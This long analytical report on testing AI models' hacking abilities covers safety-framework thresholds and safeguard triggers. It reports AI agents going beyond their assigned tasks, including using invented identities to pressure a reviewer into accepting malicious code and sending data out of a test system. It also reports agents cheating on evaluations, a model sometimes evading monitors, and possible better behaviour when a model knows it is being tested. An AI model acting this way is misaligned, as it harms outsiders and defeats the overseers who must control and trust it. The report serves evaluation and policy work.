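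In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the person reviewing the code, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

On July 28, three days after the behavior began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

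AISI was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In August it had promised to require staff to justify internet access rather than grant it by default, and to check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

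Irregular, whose tests supply much of the public evidence on AI hacking, had an incident as well. CyberScoop reporter Johnson quotes a statement that Irregular had also disclosed related incidents involving other AI developers in the same testing environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that the company has fixed the problems, notified those affected and added safeguards, though its full audit was still under way.

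In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had strengthened its containment, including with offline environments, and tested it by having its best models try to escape. The tests found further weaknesses, which suggests that a developer can't assume an environment is secure just because no earlier model has escaped from it.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, advises testers not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. This is especially important in tests of ability, where testers often switch those safeguards off. The guidance recommends limiting what agents can access and practicing emergency shutdowns.

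Stronger containment can change scores. An agent without internet access can't download a tool it needs, which may lower its score. It also can't look up published solutions, which may have raised earlier scores. Results from before and after a change in containment may not be comparable, even for the same model on the same tasks. Testers could keep the test more realistic by providing local copies of common tools and documentation and checking that they contain no solutions.

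### Ability and willingness

Being able to attack a real organization is different from being willing to do so without permission. A very capable model might always stay within its task, while a weaker one might often go beyond it and fail.

AISI's runs give a rough measure of willingness. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in 44 combined runs. These rates are less precise than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left material that later agents found and used, so its behavior may have influenced several runs.

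The conditions also encouraged the behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. Agents also exceeded the task in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly, so these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior. But the 21% shouldn't be taken as the rate at which Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary work.

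AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may not be willing to harm anyone, though its actions can do the same damage. Better instructions might correct that agent, but they would be less likely to stop one that knew the targets were real.

Testing willingness in a simulation is safer but has a similar weakness, because a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement might disappear in real use. But in September,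 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

An agent's willingness to break the rules can also distort its ability score. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating may earn an agent credit for a task it couldn't otherwise do. Testers may also accidentally make a task impossible without cheating, so that an agent that follows the rules fails it. Testers should count only successes within the permitted scope towards the ability score, and report separately how often agents went outside that scope, even when this gained them nothing.

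### What a report must state

For someone to compare a score with another, the report that contains it needs to state:

- the exact version of the model and of the test, and the dates of the runs
- the harness, including who built it and whether it coached the model
- the limit on each attempt, and how many attempts reached it
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or counts the best attempt
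- what the agent received at the start, such as source code, a patch or a password
- which software defenses were on, and whether any defenders could respond
- which safeguards were on, and how many attempts ended in a refusal or a block
- whether the agent had internet access, and what restrictions applied
- how many attempts failed for technical reasons or went beyond the task, and how the testers counted them

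Most of these facts can be stated in a few words, and none requires publishing an exploit or a method of attack. When two tests differ on several of them, comparing the percentages can be worse than making no comparison, because the result looks more precise than it is. The best solution is to run both models again under the same conditions, as Irregular did when it retested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside GPT-6 Astra.

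Common rules would help when retesting isn't possible. Government institutes from ten countries and regions, including the UK, the US and the European Union, completed their first joint guidance on evaluating AI in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outsiders will still need a way to check that testers followed such rules. Lee and Brumley published their code and the full records of every public model's runs, so others can recount the failures and refusals. For tests on secret flaws, testers could publish a table listing each run's outcome, cost and reason for ending. This would allow much of the same checking without revealing how any attack worked.

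## How safety frameworks define a dangerous level

A safety framework describes which abilities an AI developer would consider dangerous in a model and what the developer will do if a model has them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The wording of a framework's danger threshold determines which test results count. For example, a model can reach a threshold for finding and exploiting flaws even if it scores poorly on evasion.

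### Which abilities the thresholds name

Five documents matter most here:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two cyber levels, High and Critical.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one, called Cyber uplift level 1. Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no cyber threshold.
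- Meta's Frontier AI Framework, in its 2025 version, lists catastrophic attacks and sets levels by how much a model would help someone carry them out.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of cyber offense.

The table shows which abilities each wording mentions. OpenAI's Critical level has two rows because a model can reach it in either of two ways.

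| Threshold or provision | Finding flaws | Working exploits | Evasion | Campaigns | Help for a human attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Critical, first condition | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Critical, second condition | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | No | No | No | Attacks in general | Yes |
| Meta (2025) | Yes | Yes, and reliable | No | Yes | Yes |
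| EU code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these definitions mentions evading detection, although an intruder must do so to complete a campaign on a guarded network. The closest is OpenAI's December 2025 explanation of its High level, which covers models that could significantly help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework's own definition of High mentions neither stealth nor help for a human, so testers would run different tests depending on which text they used. Google DeepMind has a separate level for stealth, but it concerns a model evading its developer's oversight, not a victim's security staff.

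Only Meta's wording requires exploits to be reliable. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that wrote one working exploit in fifty attempts could arguably meet the threshold, because it has shown that it can write one. This isn't unreasonable when an attacker can make fifty attempts, but it leaves no fixed way to compare the success rates in most published tests with the threshold.

Meta's 2025 framework has three levels, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes as release, do not release, and stop development. A model reaches the top level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the listed attacks. Under a literal reading, a model wouldn't reach that level if attackers could already get the same result from a competitor's model, however dangerous both were.

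Anthropic's main policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but not for cyber offense. It reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sorts models into tiers for cyber offense. Anthropic published it to comply with a California law. Even without a cyber threshold in its main policy, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public as a precaution.

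The EU code's broad description of cyber offense covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks possible, either by lowering the skill attackers need or by increasing the damage they can do. Its examples include automated flaw discovery and exploit writing. The code doesn't set a dangerous level itself but requires companies that sign to define their own measurable tiers, so two signatories could test the same model and reach different conclusions without either breaking the code.

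### From High to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Under the framework, it could do this by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The second route doesn't require zero-days, so a model that automated finding and exploiting unpatched N-days could qualify.

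OpenAI's tests for this level were much narrower than its definition. In December 2025, the company warned that each new model might reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Capture-the-flag tests are puzzles with planted flaws, so they can't show that a model could automate an attack on a protected company. They were still a reasonable warning sign, because a model that fails them is unlikely to manage a real attack.

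OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By September it had retired the puzzles, along with a second test called CVE-Bench, because its models had reached the top of the scale.

OpenAI's plain-language explanations make High and Critical sound more alike than its framework does. In 2025, the company described High as including working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Critical as finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. If "well-defended" and "well-protected" mean the same thing, the levels differ almost entirely in how many systems the model can exploit and how little help it needs.

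### Thresholds based on harm

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by a consequence rather than an ability. A model reaches it if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added together. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%. The additional expected harm would be

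(0.015 − 0.010) × $100 billion = $500 million a year

That presumably crosses the threshold if "at severe scale" describes the $100 billion attack, but it may not if the phrase describes the $500 million of expected harm.

No public test measures either probability. A trial could compare how quickly people complete an attack with and without a model, but converting the result into expected harm would also require estimates of how many attackers would use the model, whom they would target and how defenders would respond. A control group with no generative AI also represents fewer and fewer real attackers, because many already have access to it.

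Google DeepMind uses what it calls alert thresholds, which draw on test results and expert opinion and are meant to flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level. A model that crosses one gets a closer assessment, which the company acknowledges often involves subjective judgment.

This approach can cover any ability that leads to harm, including evasion and tricking employees, without listing them all. But outsiders will find it very hard to check whether the company applied it correctly. OpenAI also ties its framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its cyber thresholds describe only abilities, though, so testers can compare them directly with test results.

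### The two conditions for Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

1. Without human intervention, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets and carry it out.

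The first condition requires a model to both find and exploit flaws in the same target, as in FrontierCyber. A perfect score on ExploitBench can't meet it, because the testers supply the flaws. A long list of crashes in well-protected programs can't meet it either, because crashes alone don't show that the model can exploit the flaws behind them.

The framework doesn't give a number for "many", and the right number depends on which systems are being counted. If "many" meant more than half of all hardened systems, two successes on two randomly chosen systems would be far too few. At the usual confidence level, they would show only that the success rate is at least about 22%, while five out of five would show that it is at least about 55%. If "many" instead means a few dozen widely used products, the tester could count them.

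Test results have to include failures, because a list of successes alone doesn't distinguish two successes in two attempts from two in forty.

OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, while Irregular uses "fully hardened." No published definition of these terms would let an outsider decide which real products qualify. For a browser, a sensible test would require the current official release with its normal defenses on. For the second condition, the target may be a whole organization, so hardening should arguably include people who watch the network and respond. The threshold would then include evasion, which its wording leaves out.

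Hospitals, banks and power companies run browsers and operating systems, so an exploit for either is relevant to critical infrastructure, even though neither is critical infrastructure by itself. Such an exploit doesn't show that a model could disrupt a power station. OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems among its catastrophic scenarios, but none of the tests it cited for GPT-6 Astra was designed to measure that.

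The phrase "without human intervention" can't exclude every human act, because somebody always chooses the target and starts the run. OpenAI's own tests suggest a workable rule. When its experts supervised Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI barred them from contributing ideas, pointing Astra at familiar parts of the code, or steering it away from dead ends. People do all three in most research with AI agents.

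Under a strict reading of the rule, the experts intervened when they asked Astra to adapt its browser exploit to the official release. But the request gave Astra little information that an attacker wouldn't have learned by watching the exploit fail, and the operating system test had no such interruption. The company's plain-language version of the rule, "without a person guiding each step", is much looser because it would allow a person to guide some of the steps.

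**Novel.** The second condition requires a new strategy, but the framework doesn't define how new it must be. Its examples of novel operations include previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and new ways of controlling hacked machines. If one zero-day makes a strategy novel, this condition partly overlaps with the first. If the whole plan has to be new, testers would need experts to compare it with earlier attacks, which no public benchmark scores. MITRE's catalogue could help identify unfamiliar techniques, but a plan can be original even if every technique in it is well known.

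### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments. The announcement included no scores and did not specify which of the two conditions was in doubt.

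"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than "meets". A company may be unable to rule something out because its tests found strong evidence for it, or because they were too weak to tell. The lower standard makes sense as an early warning, since OpenAI could tighten security around the model while its experts kept testing.

The framework's formal requirement is stricter. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company described a narrower pause, covering work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. On August 28, after putting new safety requirements in place, it restarted a large training run for future versions. It declared the threshold met four days later. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI followed the framework, because that depends on when it finished specifying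 the Critical standard and whether the halt applies before a formal declaration.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It released the model on September 3, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Outsiders had almost no time to examine the evidence before release, though OpenAI had been strengthening those safeguards for weeks.

Once a model reaches Critical, the framework requires safeguards to cover development as well as release, but it doesn't forbid releasing the model. The release two days after the declaration may look like a broken promise because Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe.

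OpenAI again didn't specify which condition Astra had met, but its summary restates only the first. The evidence in the announcement and the system card mostly concerns that condition as well:

| Evidence | Did Astra have to find the flaw? | How well protected was the target? | Relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No | Normal defenses, but no complete browser | First, exploitation only |
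| OpenAI's newer V8 test | No, but it found and used two zero-days | Included official Chrome releases | First |
| Browser and operating system | Yes | Hardened, according to OpenAI | First |
| Sandbox Bench | Yes | First layer of defense only | First |
| FrontierCyber | Yes | No success on a fully hardened target | Mainly first |
| CyScenarioBench | Not the purpose of the test | Varied scenarios | Second |

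The browser and operating system results come closest to the first condition. They involved zero-days, working exploits, strong protections and very little human help. FrontierCyber adds many other kinds of product. The flaws Astra found there varied widely in severity, and one of the severe ones let a user without a password read and change data in a popular cloud database. "All severity levels" is therefore one of the easier parts of the definition to satisfy.

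No published test shows that Astra can break many hardened systems. One set of tests shows that it can break many systems, and another shows that it can break two hardened ones. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" long evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, but it reports results only for those two. Readers would need to know how many other targets Astra failed on, if any. If there were no other targets, two is a small number to call "many".

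OpenAI's conclusion still seems right as a precaution. Browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined programs, and a model that can break both probably has a good chance against much other software. If OpenAI had waited for a proper count, it would have treated Astra as less dangerous while collecting zero-days in one product after another. But the published evidence shows only that Astra probably meets the first condition.

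A better test could avoid revealing anything useful to attackers. An outside organization could choose 20 current products in advance, turn on their recommended protections, and give the model the same amount of time on each. It could then publish the number of successes and withhold the products' names until their makers had issued patches. If the model broke 15 of the 20, and the products were a fair sample, the organization could be confident that the model would break at least 54% of similar products.

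### AISI's later view

The second condition had much less support in September. Astra had done well on CyScenarioBench's long attacks, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular reported whether any of its strategies were new. Irregular provided the system card's only outside assessment of cyber ability. AISI's contribution was about how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning.

When AISI released the Zero Energy results on December 1, it said that the success of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the test supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical. AISI's view is valuable because it built the test and has no product to sell.

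The results fit the second condition better than the first, because the agents had only a high-level goal and had to find their own way through a protected network. On a generous reading of "novel", they carried out a new strategy against a hardened target.

Under a strict reading of the condition, several things are missing. A configuration mistake gave the agents a foothold, so they didn't carry out the whole attack from first access to final goal. Nobody was defending the network. The condition also refers to hardened "targets", and Zero Energy is only one network. AISI's result makes OpenAI's decision more credible, but it can't replace the missing count of hardened products, because the two conditions concern different abilities.

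A test that met the strict reading would start the agent outside several well-protected networks, with trained defenders who could disconnect it. Independent experts would then judge whether its plan was new. Each element is possible separately, and some tests already have active defenders, but no public test of a leading model combines them all.

OpenAI's framework also has no cyber level above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, but both have the same rating, and a model ten times faster would get it too. The EU code requires its signatories, including OpenAI, to define at least one risk tier that their model hasn't reached. For cyber offense, OpenAI would have to define that tier outside the levels it now publishes. It could base a higher level on something the current wording omits, such as how often the model succeeds against active defenders or how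 cheaply it can repeat an attack on new targets.

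## Which results should trigger safeguards

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical mainly because it could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them. A developer could reasonably introduce safeguards based on other evidence, or much earlier. The choice of trigger matters because a model can pass one kind of test and fail another, and because safeguards also hinder people who defend computers.

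### Exploits or whole campaigns

One argument for basing safeguards on exploit writing is that few people can write exploits for modern browsers and operating systems, which has long limited what attackers can do. If a model removes that limit, ordinary criminals could carry out attacks that once needed a government's budget. Exploit writing is also relatively easy to measure, so a developer can set a precise rule, such as restricting access once a model exploits a quarter of the flaws in a new set with the normal defenses on.

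But many criminals don't need to write exploits. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an underground economy with brokers who sell access to networks and markets for attack tools. He argues that no single task holds most of this economy back, but that private AI agents could change it greatly by helping with many tasks at once. If he is right, a model could be very useful to an extortion gang even if it produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. However, these markets also strengthen the case for an exploit trigger, because one person who uses a model to write a good exploit can sell it to gangs that don't use the model themselves.

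Others would wait for evidence that a model can carry out a whole campaign, since an exploit by itself harms nobody. The insurance company loses its customer database only if the intruder also finds the right machine, gets into it and takes the data out. Safeguards triggered by this evidence would also cover a model that relies on stolen passwords and insecure settings instead of exploits.

Safeguards that trigger only when a model can carry out an entire attack campaign alone may come too late, because a human attacker can supply whatever the model lacks. A model that does nine-tenths of a campaign may already be dangerous in skilled hands.

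The same model can meet one trigger but not the other. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become free to download. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model produced no full exploits for ExploitBench's 41 flaws, but took over the whole simulated network in The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 would therefore have met a trigger set at one completed campaign but not an exploit trigger. The Last Ones has a planted attack route and no defenders, so a campaign trigger needs to specify how well protected the network must be.

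### Cheap attacks on known weaknesses

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined tools designed for authorized security testing with cheap open-weight models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent.

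This suggests a trigger based on the cost of a break-in. Suppose one break-in in 50 earns a criminal $10,000, so the average break-in earns $200. A criminal who spends $500 on each break-in loses money, but if the cost falls to $5, the same attack makes an average profit of $195, even though nobody has gained a new ability. Testers could measure this cost by giving an agent many ordinary, badly maintained networks to attack and recording what each successful break-in costs.

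Known flaws can also lead to serious exploits. In the Epoch AI report *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

A cost trigger would probably apply to most capable models, including ones that attackers already have, so restricting one more model would do little to stop the attacks. The NCSC thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Much of the remedy for this kind of attack is therefore better security at the targeted organizations, rather than action by AI developers.

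The NCSC's evidence may also underrepresent skilled attacks, because an agency mostly learns about attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC describes the AI-assisted attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be stealthier.

The NCSC was more urgent in December, when *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* advised that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for all organizations. This is compatible with the November findings, which concern what attackers have done so far rather than what the best models can do. A developer that waited to see novel exploits in real attacks before adding safeguards would be too late to prevent the harm from those attacks.

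### What freely available models can already do

Restricting a model that adds nothing to what free models can already do hinders defenders somewhat while barely affecting attackers. Many people therefore want safeguards to be triggered by how much a model adds, rather than by everything it can do.

The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them was central to a dispute between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) says the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because someone had got past their safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. It argued that the flaws found in this way were fairly simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the order on June 30,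 after CAISI tested the safeguards.

Nobody had agreed on a way to measure how much the bypass added. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating such bypasses. A bypass scores 0 if a publicly available tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time.

The Kimi K3 assessment compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the most capable US models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Those US models also fully exploited an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. In July, a leading closed model could therefore do much more than the models anyone could download, especially in writing exploits.

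UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small set of tests. They also switched off safeguards on the US models, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' abilities. The gap between what ordinary users could get from the US models and from Kimi K3 was probably smaller, and might even have favored Kimi K3.

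A developer that used July's free models as its baseline in September would have overestimated what its own model added, because a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had since appeared. The Chinese company Z.ai announced it in August, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own. That paper came from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled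 tests, researchers say* (2026).

In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model could match it in March or April 2027.

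That date is only a rough guide, because the lag differs between abilities. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks, but almost seven months behind on cyber ranges. AISI also warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. A trigger based on added ability should therefore compare models separately on exploit writing and on campaigns, instead of relying on one average.

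More seriously, a moving baseline can let danger grow in small steps. Suppose each new free model is 5% more useful to attackers than the last. None would cross a trigger set at 10%, but after ten releases the total increase would be 63% (1.05^10 = 1.63). A baseline fixed to the free models available on a particular date would avoid this, although the comparison would become less realistic over time. A fixed baseline makes most sense for a developer that plans to publish its own model's weights, because that release would permanently raise the moving baseline for everyone else.

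### The model or the whole system

Riegler and colleagues argue that hacking ability is a property of the model, the harness and the test method together. In one experiment, they gave a very small model a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. A system that combined the model with conventional analysis tools and hand-prepared material found all nine. Without that help, the model triggered none of them and correctly pointed to the faulty code for only two.

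It would have been a serious mistake to credit the model with the nine flaws, because it contributed almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they had refined their tools against the same nine flaws over five versions, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on other software. For the same reason that the model deserves little credit, the experiment can't show how much a harness adds to a strong model. On that question, the researchers cite another study in which a single model's success rate on general computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the harness.

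So a developer's test result is a lower bound, because someone else may build a better harness, as Booz Allen's experience with Claude Sonnet suggests. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and want the people who assemble harnesses to share the duty of assessment. They point out that EU law doesn't clearly cover these people. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a harness uses none.

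Criminals won't assess their own harnesses. The proposed duty would apply to testers, companies that build products on models, and buyers who rely on published scores. It could make those scores more accurate, but it can't replace a trigger that applies to the model, because only the developer can restrict a closed model before release. Riegler and colleagues accept that such restrictions are necessary and argue only that they aren't enough.

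Under a workable rule, the developer would test its model in several harnesses, including the best public one, and act on the highest score. It would also retest when a much better harness appeared, even if the model hadn't changed. Retesting works for a closed model because the developer can still tighten access after a worrying result, but once the weights are public it is too late to do so.

### Acting before the dangerous level

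If a developer waits until a test shows that a model is dangerous, it has probably waited too long. The test may understate what the model can do, the model may improve before the next test, and safeguards take time to build. AISI saw a large improvement between two versions of Mythos Preview without any new release. A simple rule that allows for all this is

trigger = dangerous level − growth before safeguards are ready − likely underestimate

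Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can break into 50% of a set of protected products. Its models gain five percentage points a month, it tests every two months, and it needs a month to prepare safeguards. A model could then gain 15 points before the safeguards are in place. If a better harness might add another 10, the trigger should be 25%. The right numbers are uncertain, but a developer that sets the trigger at 50% is assuming that the model won't improve before safeguards are ready and that a better harness would add nothing.

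If the trigger is set low, some models will get safeguards they don't need, which makes those models less useful to defenders. Developers may also start to treat warnings as routine if every new model sets one off.

OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out the Critical level worked as a low trigger of this kind. When a developer must act unless it can rule out a threshold, weak tests lead to restrictions, so it has a reason to pay for better ones. If it had to act only when a model clearly met the threshold, weak tests would let it carry on as before.

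No test can rule out a capability completely, though, so the rule needs to state a success rate and a level of confidence. At the usual 95% level, Kimi K3's failure to fully exploit any of 41 flaws is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7%, and Astra's seven failures on FrontierCyber's Elite challenges are consistent with a rate of up to about 35%. To rule out a success rate above 10%, a developer would need at least 29 tries, all of them failures. It could therefore do so for Kimi K3 on flaws like those in ExploitBench, but not for Astra on Elite challenges. Even then, the result would apply only to the model in the harness tested.

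A finding of "cannot rule out" best supports steps that a developer can quickly reverse, such as keeping a new model away from the internet or delaying its release by a few weeks. It is a weaker reason to permanently deny defenders a tool.

### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards for two dangers, people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorized.

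OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, including some that could have legitimate uses. OpenAI also uses separate programs to check for misuse and monitors more of high-risk users' activity than before.

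Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%, but it solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. If both comparisons applied to the same requests, an abuser would get about half as much help from Astra as from Sol. However, the comparisons come from different tests, and OpenAI's other safeguards should stop some of what the refusals miss. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of being answered, an abuser who sent five would still have about a 36% chance of getting at least one answer, so developers also need to monitor accounts over time.

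Refusal rates also depend on how testers grade the answers. In another experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an AI judge rated 40% of 225 attempts to misuse an older Claude model as successful. A researcher who read those responses found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often counted a well-organized refusal as compliance. Only one person reviewed the responses, in a single pass, but the difference is large enough to justify checking samples by hand.

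OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got them first, and members of Daybreak Blue, its program for defenders, were to follow. The company's published results on its newer V8 test reflect the abilities available to Daybreak Blue members, not to ordinary customers. Screening those members and protecting their accounts from theft are therefore important safeguards.

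OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can automatically halt a task to stop unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack decoy systems instead of doing difficult ExploitGym tasks. Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but AISI's simulations were less favorable, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in OpenAI's own tests.

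Anyone who stole Astra's weights could run it without OpenAI's monitoring or access rules. In response, OpenAI isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. It also monitors all internal use and requires each model to pass an alignment check before staff can use it. These measures have to start during development, because a model could be stolen or misbehave as an agent before its release.

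### Matching safeguards to abilities

A rating such as Critical doesn't specify which safeguard would help most. Separate test results can, because each ability creates a somewhat different problem. One reasonable way to match them is:

| What the tests show | Safeguards that fit best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Early access for software makers, and help with checking reports | Makers need time to patch |
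| Exploiting known flaws cheaply | Limits on bulk use, action against resellers, faster patching | Low cost lets attackers try many targets |
| Exploiting unknown flaws in protected software | Verified access, strict refusals for others, strong protection of the weights | One success can affect millions of machines |
| Evading defenders | Refusals with few exceptions, private sharing of warning signs with defenders | Few users need this help, and no patch fixes it |
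| Running whole campaigns | Monitoring across an entire task, and the power to stop it | Each step may look harmless by itself |
| Acting outside the assigned task | Isolated test systems, monitoring of internal use, alignment checks | The danger exists even with an honest user |

A developer could use several triggers at once under this arrangement. A high score for finding flaws might lead only to early access for software makers, while a moderate score for exploiting protected software would also restrict access for everyone else. This resolves much of the dispute over exploits and campaigns, because neither result alone has to determine every safeguard. The arrangement would be harder to run than a single rating. It also needs decent tests for every row, and evasion does not yet have one.

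Most of these safeguards require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. AISI notes that users can also often undo a model's training to refuse requests, so developers of open models have to act before release.

Two Chinese companies tried different safeguards in 2026. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organizations can use their most capable models for exploit work. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

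Two weeks is very little time to find and patch flaws. Reducing a model's ability to turn flaws into attacks suits open-weight models better, because the protection doesn't depend on watching users. Its value depends on the ability staying reduced when somebody trains the model further, so testers should check that before release. Reducing the ability may also make the model worse at defensive work that uses the same skills.

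### What safeguards cost defenders

Security staff study malicious programs, test exploits and look for ways into their own networks. Their requests for an AI model's help with this work can look much like an attacker's to a program that checks for misuse.

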